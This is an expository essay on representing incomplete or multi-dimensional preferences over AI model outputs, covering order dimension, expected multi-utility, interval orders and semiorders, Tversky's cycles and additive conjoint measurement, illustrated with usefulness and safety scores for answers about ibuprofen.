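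Approximation doesn't help much. *Parameterized and Approximation Algorithms for Boxicity* (2012) cites a proof that, for n outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, unless NP = ZPP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = ZPP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem without error in polynomial expected time.

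Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, apply these results to trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent produces. They allow a human expert to leave pairs incomparable. They conclude that the smallest utility vector that exactly represents the expert's preferences has as many components as the order dimension, and that constructing it is NP-hard.

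Their practical alternative is to divide the trajectories into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set whose members are all comparable. For each chain, they build a complete order that puts its members above every trajectory incomparable with them. Two incomparable trajectories always belong to different chains, so each ranks above the other in at least one order. The number of chains equals the width, the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable trajectories. For the ibuprofen answers, the chains are A and A+, B and B+, and C alone, so the method gives three functions, although two are enough. It runs in time polynomial in the number of trajectories, but that number can grow exponentially with their length. The method also takes the expert's partial order as given, so it does not address how to learn a vector of utilities from labels.

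### Order dimension does not count people's values

The order dimension of people's preferences can be lower or higher than the number of values they hold. Suppose reviewers also score the five answers for honesty, and the honesty scores put the answers in the same order as the safety scores. The reviewers now care about three things, but the dimension is still 2. A larger sample might include answers that honesty and safety rank differently, and this might raise the dimension. Adding outputs can never lower the dimension, so a sample gives only a lower bound for the full set.

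The dimension can also exceed the number of values. The earlier reviewer judges only overall quality but misses small differences. If we treat outputs she can't tell apart as incomparable, A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. That order has dimension 2, although she judges only one value.

The functions in a representation also don't have to be the values people had in mind. Usefulness and safety represent the five answers exactly, but so do f and g, each of which mixes the two. A developer who recovers f and g from a reviewer's comparisons should not conclude that they are the reviewer's values.

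### Lotteries over outputs

A language model samples its outputs, so the same prompt can produce A+ one time and B+ the next. Comparing two versions of a model therefore means comparing lotteries over outputs, so functions that represent only the order of the outputs are not enough for this.

Drago and colleagues give an example with a best, a middle and a worst trajectory. The first policy produces the best and the middle trajectory half the time each. The second produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the first policy averages 3 and the second 3.2, so the second is ahead. Utilities of 4, 2 and −2 represent the same order, but the averages are then 3 and 2.8, so the first is ahead.

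Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extend expected utility theory to preferences over lotteries that may be incomplete. They assume that the preferences are transitive, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that two standard axioms hold.

- **Independence.** If lottery p is at least as good as q, then mixing each with the same lottery r, in the same proportions, doesn't change this. For example, if A+ is at least as good as A, then a model that gives A+ 30% of the time and B otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A 30% of the time and B otherwise.
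- **Continuity.** If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

The expected multi-utility theorem states that, when the possible outcomes form a compact metric space (as any finite set does), preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions with

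$$p \succeq q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the average of u when p determines the outcome. Whenever p is at least as good as q, the proof treats p minus q as a direction in which probability can move without making things worse. Independence implies that these directions form a convex cone, meaning that adding or rescaling them gives another acceptable direction. Continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function.

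Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, extended the result to lotteries each with finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from a countable set. This covers texts of any finite length, since there are countably many such texts. He also proved that, under his continuity condition, the corresponding theorem fails for every uncountable set.

The set U is unique in a weaker sense than an ordinary expected utility function. We can multiply any function in it by a positive number, add a constant, add two of the functions together, or take a limit of such functions, and the result will still be consistent with every verdict. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations generate the same closed collection from both. If the set contains just one non-constant function, this reduces to the usual rule that u and au + b are equivalent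 when a is positive.

### A mixture that dominates C

Suppose the usefulness and safety scores are expected utilities, so that averaging them makes sense. An even mixture of A+ and B+ then averages (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 on usefulness and (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 on safety. This mixture dominates C, which scores 6 on usefulness and 5 on safety. Neither A+ nor B+ dominates C alone, because A+ is less safe than C and B+ is less useful.

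This comparison requires a cardinal scale for usefulness and another for safety, but no exchange rate between them. If the risk in A and A+ were serious enough to lower their safety scores from 3 to 0, the five answers would keep the same order on safety, but the mixture's average safety would fall to 4 and the mixture would no longer dominate C.

The two representations of the five answers also differ on lotteries. A model that gives A+ 30% of the time and B+ 70% averages 5.5 for usefulness and 6.5 for safety. If U contains usefulness and safety, this mixture is incomparable with C, which is more useful but less safe. If U contains f and g, the mixture is better than C, since it averages 17.5 on f and 18.5 on g, against 17 and 16. The results differ because the two sets allow different weights on usefulness and safety. So a developer can know how every pair of single answers compares and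 still not know how to compare two models that sample from them.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to doubt that the even mixture is better than C. His Negative Dominance principle requires that if one lottery is better than another, some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Under the mixture, a user receives either A+ or B+, and neither is better than C, so the principle implies that the mixture isn't better than C either. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given other plausible conditions. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence in its full form.

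Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies Negative Dominance. If no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, completeness makes every outcome of the second at least as good as every outcome of the first, so the first lottery can't be better. This argument fails without completeness, because two outcomes may be incomparable when neither is better. A defender of independence can argue that Negative Dominance is attractive only because we are used to complete preferences, but Lederman considers it no less plausible without them.

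He avoids a stronger principle, the Vague Sure Thing principle of Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which requires two mixtures to be incomparable whenever we can pair up their parts so that the two members of each pair are incomparable. In the ibuprofen example, A+ is incomparable with B, and B+ with A, so the principle would make an even mixture of A+ and B+ incomparable with an even mixture of A and B, although the first is plainly better. Negative Dominance doesn't have this consequence, since A+ is better than A.

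The choice between independence and Negative Dominance depends partly on why A+ and B+ are incomparable with C. Suppose there is a correct exchange rate that we don't know, as Regan would hold, and that we add the scores at that rate. A+ is better than C if a point of safety is worth less than 1.5 points of usefulness, and B+ is better than C if it is worth more than two-thirds of a point of usefulness. At every rate, then, at least one of them is better than C, and so is the mixture. Negative Dominance gives no reason to reject the mixture, because we were wrong to think that neither part was better. If there is no correct rate, Lederman's objection is stronger.

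The number of users also matters. A developer who answers the question for a thousand users can expect more total usefulness and safety from the mixture than from C. But about 500 users would get an answer with a safety score of 3, so a developer who cares about each user separately may reasonably prefer to send everyone C.

### Newer representations

A multi-utility representation gives every output a value on every function, even when nobody can compare the outputs. Bosi and colleagues let each function cover only some of the outputs. For the ibuprofen answers, one function could cover A and A+, another could cover B and B+, and none would cover C. Two outputs are incomparable if no function covers both or if the functions that cover both disagree. These partial functions describe the same verdicts without assigning numbers to comparisons the reviewer never made, and they can also represent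 some intransitive rankings.

In *Beyond Scalars*, Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu (2025) give each option a set of utility vectors instead of a single vector. The set is a zonotope, a convex shape made by adding line segments, and each segment represents a range of values on one criterion. The authors aim to model both conflict between criteria and imprecision within them. The minimum number of criteria is the interval dimension, the fewest interval orders whose intersection gives the ranking. *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) explains that this never exceeds the order dimension, so the approach might need fewer criteria than one that uses single vectors.

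The idea is promising, but the definitions in their paper, which they label an incomplete draft, rule out intervals longer than a single point. They count x as at least as good as y on a criterion when the bottom of x's interval is no lower than the top of y's. Since every option must be at least as good as itself, the bottom of its interval can't be lower than the top. Every interval is therefore a single point, which leaves an ordinary multi-utility representation. Applying the interval test only to strict preferences would avoid this.

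*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) starts from all the functions that never rank a worse output above a better one, instead of choosing a few of them. These functions form a convex cone, and constructing it requires no judgments about lotteries. For finitely many outputs, finitely many linear inequalities define the cone. With A, A+, B and B+, for example, the inequalities are u(A+) ≥ u(A) and u(B+) ≥ u(B).

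This lets us apply linear programming to a question that Drago and colleagues leave open. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function that respects the partial order. They have no polynomial-time test for this and conjecture that the problem is hard. To test it, we can restrict the functions to values between 0 and 1, impose Aryal's inequalities, and minimise the first policy's expected utility minus the second's. If the minimum is zero, the first policy is at least as good. We can solve this linear program in time polynomial in the number of trajectories, so the conjecture seems too pessimistic when we can list them all. For long trajectories, the list may be too large to write down.

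## Interval orders and semiorders: ranking with margins

A set of utility functions leaves a pair of outputs unranked when two of the functions rank them in opposite orders. A single score can also leave pairs unranked if we ignore differences smaller than a margin of error. The resulting ranking is a semiorder if the margin is fixed and an interval order if it can vary. Both work well for noisy measurements of one quantity, but they cannot represent the conflict between usefulness and safety in the ibuprofen answers.

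### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped standard utility theory's assumption that people can detect any difference in utility, however small. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, retell his best-known example, in which someone can't tell a cup of coffee from the same cup with one more grain of sugar, however many grains it already has. If "neither is better" were transitive, she would not care how much sugar was in her coffee. Most people do care, so the relation isn't transitive.

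Luce calls such pairs indifferent, but this is weaker than saying that two outputs are exactly equally good, because indifference need not be transitive and exact equality is. It helps to call a pair unranked whenever neither output is better, whatever the reason.

A strict ranking is a semiorder if there is a score u and a fixed margin δ > 0 with

$$x \succ y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

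Peter Fishburn (1970) let the margin vary. In an interval order, each output has an interval of numbers from low(x) to high(x), and

$$x \succ y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \text{low}(x) > \text{high}(y).$$

Every semiorder is an interval order, because we can give each output the interval from u(x) to u(x) + δ.

Bosi and colleagues count x as at least as good as y whenever y is not noticeably better, which makes unranked pairs ties. This relation is complete but not transitive, so it has no multi-utility representation. If we instead count unranked pairs as incomparable, we get a partial order, which a set of utility functions can represent.

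### The conditions and the forbidden patterns

A strict ranking of finitely many outputs is an interval order exactly when no output is better than itself and the following condition holds for all x, y, z and w:

$$\text{if } x \succ y \text{ and } z \succ w, \text{ then } x \succ w \text{ or } z \succ y.$$

Intervals always satisfy this. If x's interval starts at least as high as z's, then it starts above the end of w's, so x is better than w. If z's interval starts higher, z is better than y for the same reason.

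For the converse, we list the outputs that each output beats. The condition implies that, of any two lists, one contains the other. If this failed for the lists of x and z, x would beat some y that z does not beat, and z would beat some w that x does not beat, which the condition rules out. So we can number the distinct lists by size, starting with 0 for the empty list. Let low(x) be the number assigned to x's list, and let high(x) be the number assigned to the largest list that does not contain x. Since x is never on its own list, low(x) is at most high(x). And y is on x's list exactly when low(x) is greater than high(y), as the representation requires.

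A semiorder must meet one more condition:

$$\text{if } x \succ y \text{ and } y \succ z, \text{ then for every } w,\ x \succ w \text{ or } w \succ z.$$

With a fixed margin, x scores more than two margins above z, so no w can be within one margin of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for finite sets, a score and a fixed margin can represent any ranking that meets both conditions. Infinite sets need further conditions.

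Each condition forbids one pattern of four outputs. The first forbids x beating y and z beating w when neither x nor y is ranked against z or w. The second forbids a chain of three outputs alongside a fourth that is unranked against all of them. An interval order can contain the second pattern if the fourth output's interval is long enough to overlap the other three. Up to relabelling, four outputs have 16 partial orders, of which 15 are interval orders and 14 are semiorders.

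A finite semiorder has order dimension at most 3, but interval orders can have arbitrarily large dimension, even though their intervals all lie on a single scale.

### Why margins fail for the ibuprofen answers

Under Pareto dominance, A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B. A+ and B are incomparable, and so are B+ and A. This is the first forbidden pattern, so no intervals can represent it. If they could, four statements would have to be true:

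- low(A+) > high(A), because A+ is better than A
- high(A) ≥ low(B+), because B+ is not better than A
- low(B+) > high(B), because B+ is better than B
- high(B) ≥ low(A+), because A+ is not better than B

Together they imply that low(A+) is greater than itself. The proof holds for intervals of any length, equal or unequal. It applies to any two outputs that can each be improved without becoming better than the other. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, gives the same argument for trips to Australia and South Africa, each with or without a $100 bonus. He learned the structure from Sven Danielsson, who published it in 1982.

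Both improvements are necessary. Without B+, scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and C, and 1.2 for A+ would represent dominance among the remaining four answers with a margin of 1. A developer who tests only one improvement could therefore mistake a conflict for a small difference.

This gives a second way to check whether a reviewer has merely missed a small difference. The earlier reviewer, who noticed only gaps of more than 1, valued A at 10.0 and B at 10.8. Any B+ she finds better than B must be worth more than 11.8, so she will also find it better than A. If a reviewer ranks each improved answer above its own original but neither above the other answer's original, a margin on one scale can't explain her verdicts. We don't need to know the size of her margin for this test, unlike the one that improves A by twice the smallest noticeable difference.

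The pattern does not prove that values conflict, because missing information can also produce it. The choice between the two kinds of answer may depend on which blood-pressure drug the user takes. Careless mistakes could also produce the pattern, so a developer should repeat the comparisons before relying on it.

### Gert's intervals of value

In 2004, Joshua Gert proposed modelling value itself with intervals. On his view, one item is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it. Rationality often permits more than one strength of preference, so each item has a range of permissible strengths. His Range Rule makes x better than y exactly when the bottom of x's range is above the top of y's. In Rabinowicz's illustration, an item with the range 10 to 40 is better than one with the range 5 to 9. It is not better than one with the range 5 to 30, because a person could rationally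 prefer either.

The Range Rule makes betterness an interval order, so the ibuprofen answers are a counterexample to it. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) gives two proofs against the rule. First, an item and its exact duplicate have the same range and must be equally good, but the rule does not make them equally good. Second, if two items have overlapping ranges and we improve the one whose range has the higher top, the rule requires its new range to lie entirely above its old one, and therefore above the other item's range too. The improved item is then better than the other item, but Chang holds that we can improve either of two items on a par without making it better than the other.

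Rabinowicz explains that this goes wrong because a range describes each item separately, so it can't record which strengths of preference go together. With the earlier exchange rates of 0.8 to 1.5, for example, A's total ranges from 10.4 to 12.5, and A+'s from 11.4 to 13.5. The ranges overlap, so the Range Rule leaves the pair unranked, even though A+ is exactly one point ahead at every exchange rate.

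An obvious fix is to compare the bottoms of the two ranges with each other, and the tops with each other. Under Chang's version, the Pareto Interval Rule, one item is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and the ranges differ. Items with identical ranges are equally good, and two items are on a par if one has the higher top and the other the higher bottom. She argues that, given some plausible assumptions, no other interval rule allows parity.

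The repaired rule can represent the five ibuprofen answers. If the bottom of each range is the safety score and the top is the usefulness score plus 10, A runs from 3 to 18, A+ from 3 to 19, B from 7 to 14, B+ from 8 to 14 and C from 5 to 16. The rule then ranks only two pairs, A+ above A and B+ above B. But the ends of each range are now two separate scores, and the distance between them no longer means anything.

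Two scores per item are not always enough to represent a partial order. Chang imagines that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A cocktail of any two may be better than either ingredient alone, but not better than the third juice. Her rule can't represent this case, because the juices and cocktails have order dimension 3, like the earlier answers containing one or two of a dose, an interaction warning and advice to see a doctor. Rabinowicz uses a six-item example with the same structure, and cites a theorem that comparing the two ends of each interval works only up to dimension 2. Chang concludes that no reasonable interval model can represent parity.

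Rabinowicz instead starts with permissible rankings, which are whole rankings that a person could rationally hold. One item is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Two items are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them, and on a par if two permissible rankings put them in opposite orders. A ranking may leave some pairs unranked, and two items are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked. When the permissible rankings are complete and there are finitely many items, a utility function can represent each ranking, and the model becomes a multi-utility representation.

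This model handles the ibuprofen answers easily, since the permissible rankings could be one by usefulness and one by safety, each using the other value to break ties. It also separates parity from incomparability, which is hard to do in Gert's model. Two items could be incomparable in his model only if one of them had an empty range, and that item would then be incomparable with everything.

Many people consider it true by definition that "equally good" is transitive. Rabinowicz acknowledges as a weakness that in his model this depends on the less certain assumption that permissible preferences are transitive. Chang also rejects Rabinowicz and Gert's view that we can define value by what people ought to prefer. A developer could use the intersection of several rankings without settling that dispute, but would still have to decide which rankings to include.

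### One score with error bars

Intervals are more suitable for noisy measurements of a single quantity. For example, a developer could train several copies of a reward model from different random starting points and record the lowest and highest score each answer receives.

| Answer | Lowest score | Highest score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B+ | 5.3 | 6.2 | 1st or 2nd |
| C | 4.7 | 5.8 | 1st to 3rd |
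| A | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2nd or 3rd |

B+ is better than A because 5.3 is greater than 5.0. C overlaps with both, so it is not ranked against either. An ordinary ranking by average score would put C second and hide that it might be first or last.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate ranks for AI models in a similar way. They compare every pair of models on a task, then count how many other models are significantly better or worse than each one. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of better models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number of worse ones. In simulations where some models were truly tied, the intervals from this method contained the true ranks about 98% of the time. A common alternative, which recalculates the ranks on random resamples of the data, managed about 66%.

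A leaderboard can also have wide rank intervals because models are good at some tasks and bad at others. Neuhof and Benjamini examined results for 44 models on 51 datasets from TabArena, which compares prediction models on tables of data. TabArena gives each model an overall score with a confidence interval for its average performance over the datasets, and many of these intervals overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini add a second kind of interval, which predicts a model's rank on a new dataset. More data on each task reduces measurement error, but it doesn't remove real differences in how well a model does from task to task.

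People also check leaderboards repeatedly during testing, and each check is another chance for an ordinary confidence interval to be wrong. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs rank intervals that remain valid however often people check them.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is simple, but it can miss clear differences. Suppose A's scores range from 4.1 to 5.0 across copies of the reward model, and every copy scores A+ 0.3 higher than A. A+ then ranges from 4.4 to 5.3, so the intervals overlap even though every copy scores A+ higher. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two models. It ranks one above the other only if that interval excludes zero, and otherwise treats the pair as unresolved.

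Comparing differences can produce rankings that are not interval orders. If all the copies put A+ above A and B+ above B but disagree about how the A answers compare with the B answers, the ranking contains the pattern that interval orders forbid. The developer then has a multi-utility representation, with one function for each copy. This representation keeps information that separate error bars lose, but the developer has to store every copy's scores instead of two numbers for each answer.

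### Margins within each dimension

Another option is to give usefulness and safety their own margins. We could then call x better than y if it is noticeably better on at least one dimension and noticeably worse on none. This sounds like a cautious version of Pareto dominance, but with three dimensions it can produce cycles. Suppose the margin is 1 on every dimension, so only larger differences count, and three new answers have these scores:

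| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 5 |

X is 2 points more useful than Y and only 1 point worse on each of the other dimensions, so X is better. Likewise, Y is better than Z because it is safer, and Z is better than X because it is more honest.

The rule can't cycle with two dimensions. If we measure each dimension in units of its own margin, a better answer gains more than one unit on one dimension and loses at most one on the other, so its total is always higher. But the rule is not transitive, and small losses can add up. If a developer approves three model updates, each of which adds 2 points of usefulness and removes 1 point of safety, the final model is 3 points less safe than the original. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a similar problem with a scheme that takes one cent, an unnoticeable amount, from everybody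 to make one person rich. If society approved every such scheme, changing the recipient each time could produce a cycle.

Itzhak Gilboa and R. Lapson studied a stricter way of combining margins. In a 1995 paper, they asked how a semiorder on combinations of things relates to semiorders on the separate parts, and applied the answer to decisions under uncertainty. They found that a theory of expected utility needs much weaker axioms when people miss small differences than when they notice every difference. Argenziano and Gilboa prove a similar theorem about combining different people's preferences, and we can apply its mathematics to value dimensions.

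The theorem's main condition is called Consistency. If two outputs differ on only one dimension, one is better overall exactly when it is noticeably better on that dimension. The theorem also assumes that the overall ranking is a semiorder, and that the scores are continuous and have no upper or lower limit. Under these assumptions, a change of exactly one margin on any dimension must change the overall score by exactly one overall margin. A smaller effect would make some noticeable changes on that dimension unnoticeable overall, and a larger effect would do the reverse. Since this holds whatever the levels of the other dimensions, the steps add up. With usefulness $u$, safety $s$, their margins $\delta_u$ and $\delta_s$, and an overall margin $\delta_0$, the overall score is

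$$V(x) = c + \delta_0\left(\frac{u(x)}{\delta_u} + \frac{s(x)}{\delta_s}\right),$$

where c is a constant. Strictly, the formula holds only on a grid of outputs that differ by whole numbers of margins on each dimension. Between those points, the theorem guarantees only that the overall score is continuous and rises with each dimension.

The margins therefore determine the exchange rate. Suppose a reviewer notices differences of more than a quarter of a point in usefulness and more than half a point in safety. A point of usefulness is then worth two points of safety, as in the earlier function f, and the ranking is A+, A, C, B+, B. If we swap the two margins, we get the weights of g and the ranking B+, B, C, A+, A. In both cases, the reviewer can notice every gap, so every pair is ranked.

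This is a poor reason to choose an exchange rate between usefulness and safety. Reviewers may find changes in safety harder to notice because drug interactions require specialist knowledge, but that doesn't make safety less important. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar problem in which their method would give the better bottle of wine to a connoisseur, who notices finer differences, even if the other person could have learned to appreciate it. They suggest counting the benefits of learning over time, which helps with wine but doesn't show how much safety should count.

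The theorem also requires the overall ranking to be a semiorder, which excludes the original problem. If A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, and the other pairs remain unranked, the ranking is not a semiorder, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Tversky's cycles

A third way to combine margins is to put the dimensions in order of priority. Suppose a reviewer chooses the safer answer if the safety scores differ by more than 2, and otherwise chooses the more useful one. A and C differ by 2 points of safety, so she chooses A, which is more useful. C and B also differ by 2, so she chooses C for the same reason. But A and B differ by 4, so she chooses B, which is safer, and her preferences form a cycle.

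This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. *Lexicographic aggregation of semiorders* (1992) points out that applying semiorders in order of priority need not produce a semiorder, whereas applying complete, transitive rankings this way produces another complete, transitive ranking.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people make choices like this. He designed five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A spinner showed the chances without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and selected the eight whose answers suggested intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five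 of them. They generally chose the bigger prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart. One participant described this method accurately but did not think it would make his choices intransitive.

In a second experiment, students compared college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students for the experiment. About 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive people who sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the 15 realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it.

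Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reexamined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) reports that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on his results for gambles. A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that her preferences were ever intransitive, because they might have changed between sessions. If she held each of three opposing rankings a third of the time, her majority choices could form a cycle even though each ranking was transitive. Tversky also selected participants who were likely to show the effect, so we can't tell from his results how common it is.

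His mathematical result does not depend on the experiments. In his additive-difference model, a person compares two options on each dimension, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds the results. She prefers x to y exactly when

$$\sum_i \varphi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Each function φ is continuous and increasing, and reversing a difference reverses the sign of its contribution. If every φ is linear, the rule is the same as adding up a separate score for each option, so it is transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, the rule is always transitive only if every φ is linear. With two dimensions, the functions may be nonlinear, but they must be the same apart from a change of unit for transitivity to always hold.

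Cycles can therefore occur even when a reviewer ignores no differences. Suppose she counts each usefulness difference at face value, but squares each safety difference and divides it by 3, because she thinks large safety differences matter disproportionately. A beats C because its usefulness advantage of 2 outweighs its safety disadvantage of 4/3. C beats B by the same amounts. But B beats A, because its safety advantage of 16/3 outweighs its usefulness disadvantage of 4. With three dimensions, cycles can occur even if she squares the differences on all of them. X, Y and Z again form a cycle, because each has one advantage worth 4 over the next and two disadvantages worth 1 each.

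The reviewer can still treat very unsafe answers as disproportionately bad if she applies the adjustment to each answer's safety score before comparing answers. Each answer then has a fixed total, so her preferences can't form a cycle. Tversky expected people to score options this way more often when they saw them one at a time, and to compare differences when they saw them side by side on each dimension. He also thought comparing two options on one dimension was easier than weighing different dimensions against each other, so asking reviewers to score answers separately may make their verdicts more consistent but harder to reach.

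## Preferential independence and additive scores

Preferences can't form a cycle if answers are ranked by a fixed total score, and the simplest total is a sum with one term for each value dimension. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes how developers already use such sums to train language models on several rewards at once. But a sum fits a reviewer's preferences only if an improvement on one dimension is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, which may not be the case.

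A ranking has an additive representation if each dimension $i$ has a function $f_i$ such that

$$x \succeq y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n) \ge f_1(y_1) + \dots + f_n(y_n),$$

where $x_i$ is the level of output x on dimension i. The functions can be curved, so this covers much more than weighted sums of the raw scores. For example, multiplying usefulness by safety gives 24 for A, 27 for A+, 28 for B, 32 for B+ and 30 for C. Adding the logarithms of the two scores gives the same order. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, point out that we can always rewrite a sum as a product in this way. A ranking alone therefore can't show whether a judge adds or multiplies.

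### What independence requires

A group of value dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of outputs that differ only within the group doesn't depend on their shared scores on the other dimensions. Suppose a reviewer prefers usefulness 8 to usefulness 6 when both answers have a safety score of 3. If usefulness is preferentially independent of safety, she must also prefer 8 to 6 when both have a safety score of 7. Any additive score has this property, because the shared safety score adds the same amount to both totals.

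In *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for the British government, Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009) suggest testing for preferential independence by checking whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. In their example, a trifle fails this test because people enjoy it for its proportions of jelly, custard and sponge. Nobody can say how good more custard is without knowing how much jelly there is.

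Mutual preferential independence requires every group of dimensions to be preferentially independent of the rest, so testing dimensions one at a time can miss a failure. Suppose overall value is usefulness plus the product of safety and honesty, because a warning does more good in an answer that people can believe. If all scores are positive, more is always better on each dimension, so each one passes the test. Answer P has usefulness 6 and safety 2, and answer Q has usefulness 2 and safety 4. P ranks higher, by 8 to 6, if both have an honesty score of 1, but Q ranks higher, by 14 to 12, if both have an honesty score of 3. The trade-off between usefulness and safety depends on honesty, so no sum of separate scores for each dimension can represent this ranking.

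For AI systems, a more serious failure involves the level of detail. Step-by-step instructions are better than a vague outline when a user asks how to descale a kettle, but much worse when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. An additive score with one term for detail and another for the type of request cannot represent both preferences, because the detail term would have to increase with detail for the first request and decrease for the second.

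A labeller never sees this reversal within a single comparison, because both answers respond to the same request. The reversal causes trouble when a developer fits one set of weights to comparisons from many prompts. A similar reversal can happen within one prompt, since a confident tone may improve a correct answer and make a wrong one worse.

### Correlation, causes and concepts

Preferential independence is a property of how someone ranks outputs, and it doesn't depend on whether the values are statistically correlated among those outputs. Among the five ibuprofen answers, usefulness and safety have a correlation of −0.97, but a reviewer who ranks answers by the sum of the two scores still satisfies independence. Conversely, if a chatbot gives detailed answers to half of all harmless requests and half of all dangerous ones, detail and danger are uncorrelated, but preferences about detail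 still depend on danger. Correlation does make independence harder to test, because a sample with few answers that are both useful and safe gives little evidence about how people would rank such answers.

Dodgson and colleagues give the example of a drug company that scores new compounds for commercial value and medical need. The scores tend to rise together, because drugs that meet a serious need often sell well. To find out whether need matters separately, the company can imagine two compounds with the same commercial value, one of which meets a greater need. If it prefers that one, both criteria belong in the analysis.

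Two values can also be preferentially independent when a single edit changes both. Including a dose in answer B would make it more useful and less safe, but a reviewer could still sum the two scores. Conversely, preferences about two things can depend on each other even if neither thing affects the other. Choosing a wine doesn't change the main course, but Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that most gourmets prefer red with beef and white with fish.

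It is also not enough for two values to be conceptually distinct. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby. Once she has one, she cares much less about the other.

Values that overlap can pass the independence test. Dodgson and colleagues say that checking for independence will expose double counting, because anyone scoring a duplicate criterion will want to look at the scores on the original. This only works if the scorer notices the overlap. A reviewer who scores accuracy and honesty separately may penalise the same false statement twice, and her totals will still satisfy independence.

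### The theorem for three or more dimensions

Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three dimensions affect a ranking, mutual preferential independence is enough to represent it by a sum of scores, one for each dimension. His theorem assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and covers every combination of levels. The levels of each dimension must also form a connected and separable space, such as all real numbers from 0 to 10.

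Bouyssou and Pirlot state a version that replaces continuity with conditions on the comparisons themselves.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | The judge ranks every pair of combinations consistently |
| Mutual preferential independence | The ranking on any group of dimensions doesn't depend on the levels shared outside it |
| Three essential dimensions | At least three dimensions affect the ranking |
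| Restricted solvability | If one level of a dimension makes an output at least as good as x, and another makes it no better than x, some level makes it exactly as good as x |
| Archimedean condition | A series of equal steps on a dimension can't go on forever between two fixed levels |

If solvability holds and at least three dimensions are essential, the ranking has an additive representation exactly when it meets the other conditions in the table.

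W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that, under similar continuity conditions, checking a few overlapping groups of dimensions is enough to establish independence for every group. For usefulness, safety and honesty, a developer can check that the trade-off between usefulness and safety doesn't depend on honesty, and that the trade-off between safety and honesty doesn't depend on usefulness. Independence for the other groups then follows.

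Restricted solvability requires finely graded levels, but it doesn't require that every loss on one value can be offset by a gain on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that could invest in software or in cocaine. A stronger condition, unrestricted solvability, would require some level of profit at which the two investments were equally good. Restricted solvability doesn't require this, so a reviewer can satisfy it and still reject some dangerous answers however useful they are.

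A ranking can have an additive score without satisfying solvability. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, give an example that ranks options by the sum of two dimensions, one taking all real values and the other only rational ones. No change in the rational dimension can exactly offset a difference of √2 in the other. They also prove that restricted solvability is equivalent to several forms of continuity when there are finitely many numerical dimensions and more is never worse. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalises Debreu's theorem but argues that conditions like solvability are a better starting point than continuity.

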